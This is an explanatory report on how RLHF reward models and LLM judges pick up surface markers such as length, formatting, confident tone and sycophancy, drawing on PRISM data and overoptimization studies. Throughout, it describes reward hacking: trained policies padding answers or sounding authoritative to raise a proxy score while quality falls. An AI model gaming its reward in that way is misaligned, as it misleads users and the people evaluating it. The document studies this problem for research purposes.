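# Training AI models on the attributes people say they value, and how models learn surface markers instead

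## Valued attributes, surface markers and how a reward is optimized

A company that builds an AI assistant starts with a language model that has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. It then adjusts the model so that its answers suit the people who read them. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the company trains the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly.

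The verdicts can be general ("which answer is better?") or can concern an attribute, which is a named quality that people say they value in a response, such as being factual, helpful, careful or concise. Attributes are appealing because a developer can ask people which ones matter and then train on those. But a model can raise its score for "informative" without informing anyone better, by writing more, adding lists or sounding more confident.

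### Quality, attribute and surface marker

Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. They want an informative answer, one that gives the time and whatever else they need to get it right. "Informative" is an attribute, a word people use when surveyed about what they value. Length is a surface marker, a property that anyone can see in the text without judging its content. Lists, hedging phrases and confident wording are also surface markers.

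Valued attributes and their surface markers usually go together, which makes them easy to confuse. An answer to a cooking question that covers timing, altitude and how to stop the cooking is longer than one that says "ten minutes", and for many cooks it is better. But restating the question and adding general kitchen tips can also make an answer longer. A hurried reader may still call that answer informative, although the cook has learned nothing more from it.

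Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, describe this with the lens model, an older idea from the psychology of judgment in which readers infer a quality from cues because they cannot observe it directly. The paper analyzes PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said what they value in AI responses and then rated answers from 21 models. Participants rated their chosen response as more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals (a standardized association of 0.09), although that survey item did not mention length. They also rated longer answers higher overall. The "factual and informative" rating was almost unrelated to informational density, a count of numbers and capitalized words per 100 words (0.01). Both associations are small, and counting capitalized words is a crude way to measure substance, so readers may well respond to content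 that this count misses.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Most preference training starts from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. The record usually shows which response the annotator picked and which they rejected, but not why.

To turn such records into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers response i to response j is

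P(i preferred to j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)))

Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%.

A reward model learns these scores from preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method. The developer takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, and trains the whole model to reduce the loss −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all recorded pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner scores one point higher, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

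If longer answers win somewhat more often than chance, adding points for length can help a reward model predict the verdicts, and training will tend to add those points. The loss doesn't account for why the longer answers won, so this can happen whether they contained more or only looked thorough. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found only a slight lean toward longer responses in three preference datasets, but the reward models they trained on those datasets gave scores that correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72.

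### Training against the reward

The assistant in training is the policy. For each prompt it assigns a probability to every possible response. In reinforcement learning the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With no restraint, this can end in repeated or nonsensical text that happens to score well. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the model that training starts from. The quantity to maximize is

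average of R(y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where R(y) is the reward for response y. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(policy(y) / reference(y)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows large when the policy favors responses that the reference would almost never give. The number β sets the price of moving away. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

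The problem has an exact solution, and a little algebra finds it. Since R(y) equals β × log exp(R(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm, and the objective becomes

−β × average of log [ policy(y) / (reference(y) × exp(R(y)/β)) ]

Let Z be the sum of reference(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z turns that product into a proper probability distribution and adds only a constant to the objective. What remains is −β times the KL divergence between the policy and this distribution. It reaches its maximum, zero, only when the two coincide. So the optimum is

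policy(y) ∝ reference(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived related results by 2007. Researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). Training only approximates the optimum, but the formula shows the direction in which training shifts the model.

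Suppose there are two correct answers to the egg question, a short one that gives the time as ten minutes and a padded one that takes 150 words to give the same time. The reference policy produces each half the time. The reward model scores them equally on content but adds one point to the padded answer for its length. At β = 1, the short answer has weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the padded one has weight 0.5 × e = 1.36, so the optimized policy produces the padded answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.5, the padded answer's multiplier is e², or 7.39, and its share is 88%. At β = 0.1, the short answer almost never appears.

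At β = 1, staying at half and half scores 0.50 points. Switching entirely to padding gets the full point, but the penalty subtracts 0.69, leaving 0.31. The 73% mix scores 0.62, the highest possible. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. The padded answer can become more common even when the short answer is better. If the reward model gives the short answer half a point for clarity, the padded answer still leads by half a point, and its share rises to 62% at β = 1 and 73% at β = 0.5.

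The size of the rewards matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses the same way and still produce different policies.

A developer can also optimize against a reward model without any training. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the egg example, the padded answer is selected unless every draw is short, which happens 75% of the time with two draws, 94% with four and 99.6% with eight. Researchers commonly calculate the KL distance between the selected responses and the model's usual ones as log N − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 for four draws. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) treats that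 formula as an upper bound. With only two possible answers, the true figure for four draws is 0.46, and it can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, with any number of draws.

### Reward hacking

The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, as opposed to the quality people want. Broadly, reward hacking means that optimizing the proxy makes that quality worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. When all policies are compared, including those that choose at random between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant.

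Nearly every useful proxy is hackable in that sense, so the definition does little to separate good proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. The proxy must correlate with true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than it was under the reference policy.

This is where a marker that looks harmless in a survey becomes a problem. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer about the egg:

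- a thin answer ("a few minutes"), 49.5% of the time, worth 0 to the cook;
- a full answer with the time and the method, 49.5% of the time, worth 1;
- a long ramble that never gets to the time, 1% of the time, worth 0.

The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3 based only on length. Under the reference policy, its scores correlate with real quality at about 0.85. Anyone who checked a hundred responses would find roughly one ramble and conclude that length is a good guide to informativeness. The optimum formula then gives the following.

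| Policy | Thin | Full | Ramble | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 24% | 66% | 10% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| β = 0.5 | 6% | 45% | 49% | 1.93 | 0.45 |
| β = 0.25 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 2.97 | 0.02 |

At β = 1, training on length improves the answers, because it mostly replaces thin ones with full ones. At β = 0.5, quality is below where it started, while the score has more than tripled. The reward model is the same in every row, but the mix of responses has changed, and the check covered only the original mix. Lamparth and colleagues describe this as a gap between the audit distribution, the set of responses on which people test a reward model, and the distribution that the trained policy produces.

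Experiments show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labelers, because human labels at every step would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimized against those, using both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The large model's score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. In their setup, a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to the start but did not improve the large model's score at any given distance, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimization in methods that skip the separate reward model and fit the policy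 directly to comparisons, and finds that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as picking the best of many responses from noisy comparisons, and prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

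Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further movement cannot raise this ceiling and risks over-optimization. When data is the limit, doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power. A curve of this shape also closely fitted the results of their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human.

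Singhal and colleagues grant that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize, because longer responses can be more informative. To measure how much of the reward gain was due to length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training. About 2% of the gain remained on web questions, 27% on dialogue and 53% on technical questions. These were small models from 2023, but in two of the three settings most of the reward gain came from longer responses.

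### What naming an attribute could change

There is a good argument that attributes give a reward model better information, because a bare comparison doesn't record why the annotator preferred one answer. If annotators judge "informative" and "concise" separately, the padded egg answer can tie on the first and lose on the second, and the reward model can learn from that difference.

There is also a good argument that scoring attributes separately makes the reward easier to exploit. An annotator scoring informativeness still has to infer it from cues such as length. Annotators irritated by padding can lower a general rating, but they may not lower a score for informativeness alone, so that score could track length more closely than the general rating did.

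Leaving things out of a reward is also risky. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers a worse outcome to a better one. If the owner asks only for the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic to a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together matter more. In this example, omissions are safe as long as the omitted items do not jointly outweigh any item on the list. A similar condition applies to a list of attributes, and it may not hold, because people value many things in an answer that they would never think to name.

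The arithmetic above cannot show whether naming attributes gives the learner better information, an easier target, or both. That depends on what people mean by the words they choose, how much length and tone influence their scores for each attribute, and how a policy behaves once it is trained on those scores.

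## Asking people which attributes they value

The simplest way to find out what people want from an assistant is to give them a list of attributes and ask how important each one is in general. These answers, called stated priorities, are easy to collect, and people can give them before seeing any of the assistant's responses.

A developer who plans to train a model on people's stated priorities needs to know whether those people reward the same things when they rate actual responses. If someone rates many responses of different lengths, a regression can estimate that person's revealed weight for length, which is how many points they tend to add for a longer response. Comparing stated priorities with revealed weights requires people who have both filled in the survey and rated responses, and PRISM has more than a thousand of them.

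### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

The PRISM researchers recruited 1,500 people through the crowdwork site Prolific in late 2023. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), participants first filled in a survey that included scoring each attribute's importance from 0 to 100. They then had several conversations with AI models, some on any topic they liked, some about their values and some about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 100.

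Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these opening responses. For each one they computed twelve features from the text alone. They designed seven as stand-ins for seven attributes in the survey. The other five, including length, were properties that the survey had not covered. They then fitted a regression:

rating = conversation + model + position + sum of (weight × feature)

The conversation term accounts for what answers to the same prompt share, such as the difficulty of the question and the generosity of the rater. The model term accounts for each model's average quality, and the position term accounts for any advantage from an answer's place on the screen. Each weight is therefore the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature among answers to the same prompt.

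| Survey attribute | Average stated importance (0–100) | Text feature standing in for it | Revealed weight (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Well written and coherent | 86.8 | Absence of cut-off or repeated text | +1.58 |
| Safe | 80.5 | Caution phrases | +0.05 |
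| Multiple viewpoints | 76.0 | Viewpoint phrases | +0.65 |
| Creative and inspiring | 69.8 | Variety of vocabulary | −0.07 |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | Similarity to the rater's self-description | +0.83 |
| Not in the survey | – | Length | +5.56 |
| Not in the survey | – | Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Not in the survey | – | Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Not in the survey | – | Praise or validation of the user | +0.09 |
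| Not in the survey | – | Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |

Participants gave four of the seven attributes more than 80 points on average, so a developer can learn little from the importance scores alone about what people would give up to get more of one attribute. Chen and colleagues therefore looked mainly at relative priorities, or how far each participant rated an attribute above or below their own average.

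Length had the largest weight of all twelve features. Lists and headings had more weight than any of the seven features designed to represent an attribute, except relevance. Refusal language lowered the score by more than two points.

The weight on caution phrases was practically zero, although participants had rated safety at 80.5.

That last result is weaker evidence about safety than it seems. Participants did not perceive answers with more caution phrases as safer (a standardized association of −0.01), so the phrases were a poor measure of safety. They also rated their chosen answers 85 out of 100 for safety on average, so few of those answers can have seemed dangerous to them. The near-zero weight suggests that people don't reward phrases like "consult a professional" in themselves, but it doesn't show how they would rate a harmful answer.

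All twelve features together explain only a modest part of the ratings. Model and position accounted for 19.5% of the variation among answers to the same prompt. Adding the seven features that stand in for the survey's attributes raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five that the survey left out instead raised it to 23.1%, so the two sets were about equally informative. Adding both sets raised it to 25.6%.

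The answers were also very short by current standards. The PRISM researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to keep length from distorting the comparison, and the median answer had 57. About 13% broke off mid-sentence. In answers this short, an extra sentence often adds something a reader wants, so the same weight may not apply to answers ten times as long. The weight also varied within PRISM. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in open ones, and it rose with the length of the participant's prompt, perhaps because people who write long questions expect fuller answers.

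### Three ways to measure an attribute

If stated priorities predict behavior, a participant who puts "factual and informative" well above the other attributes should reward factual answers more than other participants do. Testing this requires a measure of how factual each answer is, and Chen and colleagues tried three.

The first was the text proxy from the table. The second was a composite of all twelve features, weighted to predict how factual participants said their chosen answers were. The third was the average factuality score that other participants had given to the model that wrote the answer. This score is in effect the model's reputation for factuality, although the person rating the answer never saw it. The researchers built the composites and reputations from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

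For each measure, they let the weight on an attribute depend on the participant's stated priority:

participant's weight = average weight + γ × relative importance

If γ is zero, a person's stated priorities don't help predict what that person rewards. Averaged over the seven attributes, γ was 0.00 (standard error 0.09) for text proxies, 0.33 (0.14) for composites and 0.85 (0.23) for reputations. So stated priorities clearly matched ratings only when the measure was based on other people's perceptions. The match was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and coherence (1.43), and weak for creativity (0.31) and personal values (0.17).

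The seven reputations did more than separate good models from bad ones. People who cared more about factuality favored models that others found factual. The reputations were very similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.92, but when the researchers paired each priority with the reputation for a different attribute, the average γ fell to −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs tested in the same way. After they removed the quality common to all seven reputations, γ was still 0.29.

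The effect is small next to the weight on length. A participant who ranks an attribute one standard deviation higher than usual gives less than one extra point, on a 100-point scale, for each standard deviation of reputation. Reputations also average many people's perceptions, which cancels much of the noise in any one of them and may explain some of the gap between 0.00 and 0.85. The composites fell in between, and the data could not clearly distinguish them from either of the others.

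### Requests and reasons

Participants also wrote comments after their conversations, and Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in them. The rules flagged 24% of participants as asking for more detail and 7% as asking for brevity. An independent coder confirmed about three quarters of the flagged comments, but the rules missed around four fifths of the requests the coder would have found.

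Even by this rough measure, participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. If the relationship is linear, someone who asked for brevity in all their other conversations would give length a weight of about zero, compared with the average of 5.56. The relationship also held when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations, so the requests were not just descriptions of ratings already given. How participants ranked the seven abstract attributes against one another had no detectable relationship with the weight they gave length.

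Oddly, requests written at the end of a conversation did not track the length weight in that same conversation, where one might expect the closest link. The analysis was exploratory, since the researchers added it after writing their plan. The finding is still plausible, since people who want shorter answers can say so, and their ratings tend to agree with what they say.

People's reasons for particular choices were less useful for finding surface markers. After each conversation, participants rated how well their preferred answer had done on each attribute and how important that attribute had been in choosing it. Reported importance had a standardized association of 0.55 with their performance rating for the same attribute, but only 0.045 with the difference in length between the chosen answer and the other answers. The association with length fell to 0.026 after controlling for the performance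 rating.

A participant who says "I chose this because it was informative" is therefore probably giving a fair account of their impression, but the statement doesn't reveal what produced it. This limits what a reward model can learn about length from reasons that mention only attributes. Participants also gave both reports in the same questionnaire, after making their choice, so the reports may agree partly because people kept their answers consistent.

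### Poor insight or poor measurement

Psychologists have argued for decades about how well people know the causes of their own judgments. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson proposed in 1977 that people have limited access to those causes and rely on plausible theories to explain their judgments. On this view, people's explanations are accurate when their theory happens to be right, but they miss influences that people would not think of. For example, a rater might prefer an answer because it is long and sincerely believe they prefer it for its accuracy.

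Research on judgment analysis tests how well people know what influences their judgments. Researchers have someone judge many cases whose features vary, use regression to estimate the weight of each feature, and compare the results with the weights the person reports. Chen and colleagues summarize this literature as showing that people have real but partial self-insight. They also point out that a poor match may occur because the person lacks insight or judges inconsistently, or because the researcher measured something other than what the person had in mind.

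Choices with clearly labeled attributes largely remove the last possibility. Someone comparing homes to rent can read the price and count the bedrooms. In five studies of similar choices, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) reports average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 between the weights people said they used and the weights that best fitted their choices. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their overall method of choosing, two to three times the rate expected by chance. Participants described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did, which is hard to explain if people only apply theories available to anyone.

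*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is less encouraging. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependents. At the end of five sessions, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the weights estimated from their choices was largest among the people whose answers were most consistent. These participants based their choices on few features but reported that more had mattered. The difference between more and less consistent participants was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features instead of scoring them.

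The kidney study also shows that some disagreement comes from inconsistency. When participants saw the same pair of patients again, they changed their answer 6–20% of the time on average, so even an honest list of their priorities could not predict every answer. They changed their answer more often when some features favored one patient and some favored the other.

Poor measurement better explains the 0.00 in PRISM. People can report their weights reasonably well when everyone agrees on what the attributes are, and their priorities did match their ratings when the measure was based on human perceptions, which counting capital letters could not have shown. PRISM also didn't test whether people know how much they reward length, because its survey had no question about it. The only evidence is the comments, which suggest that people have some idea.

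Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) may have run into a similar mismatch in *LiteraryTaste*. They surveyed 60 readers about their habits and tastes, then had each reader choose the text they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary texts. The survey responses were of limited use in predicting the choices. This may be because the survey asked about such things as gripping plots and rich characters, which are hard to judge in 150-word excerpts, most of them taken at random from longer works.

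However, better measurement doesn't make stated priorities safe to train on. A reward model has to score individual responses, while a reputation belongs to a whole model. Surface markers also affect how people perceive individual responses. PRISM participants found answers with more lists more helpful and longer answers more factual. Someone who values factuality and consistently rewards whatever looks factual has good insight in one sense, but will still teach a reward model to favor length. Ratings collected one attribute at a time can have the same problem.

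People also reward some traits they would be unlikely to request. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery. With length and three other traits held fixed, each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100. Concrete, tailored content was associated with a larger increase, 4.88 points, so the raters were responding to substance too.

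Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that would separate the two explanations. Researchers would vary real attributes and concrete properties independently, and separate judges would check the attributes. Before participants rated any responses, researchers would ask them for both their abstract priorities and their concrete preferences about the same qualities. Until someone runs this experiment, the evidence favors poor measurement as the main reason for the mismatch in PRISM, though poor insight may also contribute.

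### Predicting what one person will choose

Chen and colleagues tested whether people's stated priorities improve predictions, since even accurate priorities might not. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of pairs of new responses correctly. Adding the participant's stated priorities changed that by −0.23 or +0.02 percentage points, depending on how the attributes entered the model. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered it by 0.55 points. Two sources of personal information tied for the largest gain, 0.13 points, and one of them was the participant's own comments on length, formatting and refusals. Switching to a more flexible model that treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points.

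Participants still differed in what they wanted. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the weight on length averaged 0.23 across participants, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one participant in eleven preferred shorter answers. These participants are hard to identify. Participants had a median of six conversations, and weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations barely correlated with weights from the other half (an average correlation of 0.02 across the features).

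More data per person seems to help. Chung and colleagues predicted a reader's choices with 75.8% accuracy after training a model on 90 of that reader's other choices, and with about 70% after training on 15. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers kept whichever version of each model did best on the test data. Combining choices with survey answers was not necessarily more accurate than using one person's choices alone.

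PRISM-X tested personal information on the people who had supplied it, 530 of whom returned two years after the original study. When shown what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Changes in their preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the weak link between what they say they value and what they choose.

The returning participants compared four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic model. Another had instructions describing the participant, based either on demographics alone or on a summary of their demographics, stated wishes and past ratings. The researchers had trained the other two on PRISM ratings, one on everyone's together and one with an adjustment for each individual. If participants had no preference, each model would have won a quarter of the first-round choices.

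| Model | Share of first-round choices | Average length of first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with individual adjustment | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | 262 characters |

The model with a personal description did worst, but it also wrote the shortest answers. Each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, being 44 characters shorter than the generic model would cut its odds to 0.82 of the generic model's, close to the observed 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. The individually adjusted model kept some of its lead over the generic one.

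The experiment shows that a model given a description of what people want can still lose because it writes less, and that training on ratings produces longer answers. It doesn't show that such descriptions are useless. The models were small, and the researchers had not optimized the instructions. The first answers were also only about as long as those in PRISM, so the later study doesn't show how people respond to length in the much longer answers that assistants now often give.

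### What to ask

A list of abstract attributes doesn't show how people would trade them off against length, formatting or disclaimers. If a developer then learns these tradeoffs from ratings, the reward can favor length even though nobody asked for it. A better survey would also include concrete questions, such as how long the answer to a particular question should be, whether people would rather have a list or a paragraph, and when a warning is useful and when it gets in the way.

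The questions should be about particular tasks, because the weight on length changed with the topic and the prompt. It also helps to show people some responses first and let them comment freely. Developers can then check the answers against choices they have set aside for this check. If people say they prefer brevity but never show it in those choices, they may be reporting what they think they ought to want, or the shorter responses may have left out something they needed.

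People may value some things that no questionnaire can capture. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 42 kinds of real-world judgment, such as which papers a conference accepts and which stories readers vote up. They used algorithms to search for criteria that predict each outcome and can be put into words. They then compared predictions based on those criteria with predictions from a model trained directly on the texts. The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Algorithms found these criteria by studying outcomes, so the figures measure how much someone could put into words after a thorough search, which may be much more than people mention when asked.

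Spangher and colleagues also found that the more a preference model emphasized the stated criteria, the less it reflected preferences that those criteria missed. Asking more concrete questions can capture more of these preferences, but a developer still needs people's overall verdicts to notice what the questions left out.

Concrete requests are limited too, because they depend on what people have just read. PRISM participants asked for more detail far more often than for brevity, but they were reading answers of about 57 words. The same people might well ask for brevity after a week with an assistant that writes 600-word answers, so a developer needs to repeat the questions whenever the response style changes.

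## Rating responses one attribute at a time

Once developers know which attributes people value, they need to score individual responses on them. A person or a language model can fill in a rating form, giving a number or a yes/no answer for each attribute. Researchers call a language model used this way a judge. The developers then have separate scores for "factual", "relevant" and so on, and can decide how much each should count.

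Rating each attribute separately helps only if the scores measure different things. If raters mark a confident answer as more factual because it sounds confident, the factuality score partly measures tone.

### How tone changes the errors people find

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of this. They listed ten errors that would be faults in almost any response, including factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. One group of crowdworkers marked which errors each response contained, and a different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The 900 responses were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, most of them written by language models.

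Six of the ten errors lowered the overall ratings. Refusals lowered them most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of the user's material had much less effect. An overall rating can therefore hide factual errors, which is a good reason to ask about them separately.

The researchers also checked whether workers could judge each type of error separately. They sometimes showed workers a "distractor", a response that the same model had written to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked distractors as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though they had been instructed to pass correct but irrelevant information on factuality.

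In a second experiment, the three researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular tone. Because these instructions could change how many errors the responses actually contained, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table shows the share of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone the model was told to use | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
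|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, but the researchers found the most there. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks could learn to prefer the tone with the most errors.

The percentages in the researchers' column are less certain than they look. There were five versions of the instructions, so each row probably contains about 60 expert-checked responses, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only about seven responses. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

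Tone even affected how often crowdworkers reported repetition, which people can spot without looking anything up. Crowdworkers marked 1.2% of the authoritative responses as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. The researchers also varied whether the language was simple or complex, but this made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

Overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. Hosking and colleagues point out that good responses may simply come across as more assertive. Responses written under the cautious instruction got the lowest ratings, but that instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and people have good reason to dislike refusals. Llama 2, which had been trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality.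 The models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training raised assertiveness.

The effect of a confident tone varies between datasets. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of responses with similar meanings in three preference datasets. In one, more persuasive wording raised the odds of winning by 18%, but more authoritative wording lowered them by 11%. In the other two, neither had a clear effect, and richer information raised the odds by 68% and 89%. Developers therefore have to measure how tone affects their own raters.

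### The halo effect

Psychologists call it the halo effect when a general impression of something affects ratings of its specific qualities. Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, in ratings of people. Hosking and colleagues suspect that it explains the distractor result. Workers may have quickly decided that a response was bad, and then expected it to contain errors of every kind.

Correlated scores alone don't prove a halo effect, because a writer who knows a subject well may be both more accurate and clearer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore predicts each score from estimates of the essay's quality, the rater's harshness and how demanding the criterion is. It then takes the differences between a rater's actual and predicted scores, and measures the halo effect by how strongly these differences correlate across criteria. If a rater often scores the same essay higher than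 predicted on both grammar and argument, the rater is probably scoring a general impression.

A simple model shows what using separate raters can and can't fix. Suppose that

score = quality on the attribute + general impression + noise

where each term has a variance of 1 and the two attributes are unrelated. When one rater scores both, the scores share the impression, which is one third of their variance, so they have a correlation of 0.33. Now suppose that half the variance in impressions is personal and half comes from a confident tone that affects everyone alike. If a different person scores each attribute, the personal half no longer links the scores and the correlation falls to 0.17. The effect of tone remains, however many raters the developer hires.

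Sunkavalli compared language-model judges with two trained human raters on each of two sets of student essays. On the first set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, while the human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human raters scored 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and humans, had suggested that the judges were at least as bad as people. When the human raters' figures were calculated without the judges, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. Because the results depend so much on the method, the study gives no good reason to think judges are worse than trained people, and halo figures from different studies are not comparable.

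### Language models as judges

Some judges' scores barely differ from one criterion to the next. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (*When Judgment Becomes Noise*, 2025) studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. They asked four judges to score correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict, and told them not to mix the criteria. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. The researchers call this factor collapse, because the five criteria carry little more information than one.

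The criterion scores also left much of the overall verdict unexplained. A regression on all five scores, allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions, left unexplained 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 45% in GPT-3.5 Turbo's. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 71% when the model reasoned before judging and around 90% when it did not. The unexplained variation could be noise or could reflect standards that the criteria leave out, and the regression can't separate the two.

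An earlier study of the same benchmark, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), suggests that style has a large influence. Across four judges, style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These correlations are based on each model's average scores, and a stronger model may well be better at most things, so they don't prove that judges mistake style for correctness.

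The researchers got more direct evidence by altering one model's answers in several ways and measuring how much its benchmark score fell. The score fell 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, 63% when they compressed the answers, and 96% when they rewrote them in an irritating, sarcastic tone. These changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a wrong fact may affect one sentence. But the compressed answers were supposed to keep every factual claim, and compression still lowered the score almost five times as much as changing a fact did.

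In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) designed 18 kinds of edits, each meant to damage a particular aspect of a text, and found that judges confused the criteria. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited claims so that they either covered more situations or expressed more certainty. For example, changing "some eggs crack" to "most eggs crack" widens a claim's coverage, while changing "this may help" to "this will help" adds certainty. All seven judges were better at noticing wider coverage and largely missed the added certainty. A model trained on such a judge could express more certainty in its answers with little effect on its factuality score.

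Separate scores can still combine into a good overall judgment. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) describes a method in which a judge grades search results on exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and combines the grades. The resulting ranking of search systems correlated at 0.99 with the ranking from human judgments. This supports splitting up a judgment to get a better overall result, but the four grades could overlap heavily and still produce that correlation.

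Agreement with human attribute scores is weak evidence too. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's scores for the linguistic complexity of language learners' writing had a correlation of 0.848 with human complexity scores. When asked only for an overall score, the model did better, at 0.927. The human scores for different attributes were closely related, so a good overall impression could predict all of them. A more demanding test would use responses whose attributes conflict, such as accurate answers that are badly written.

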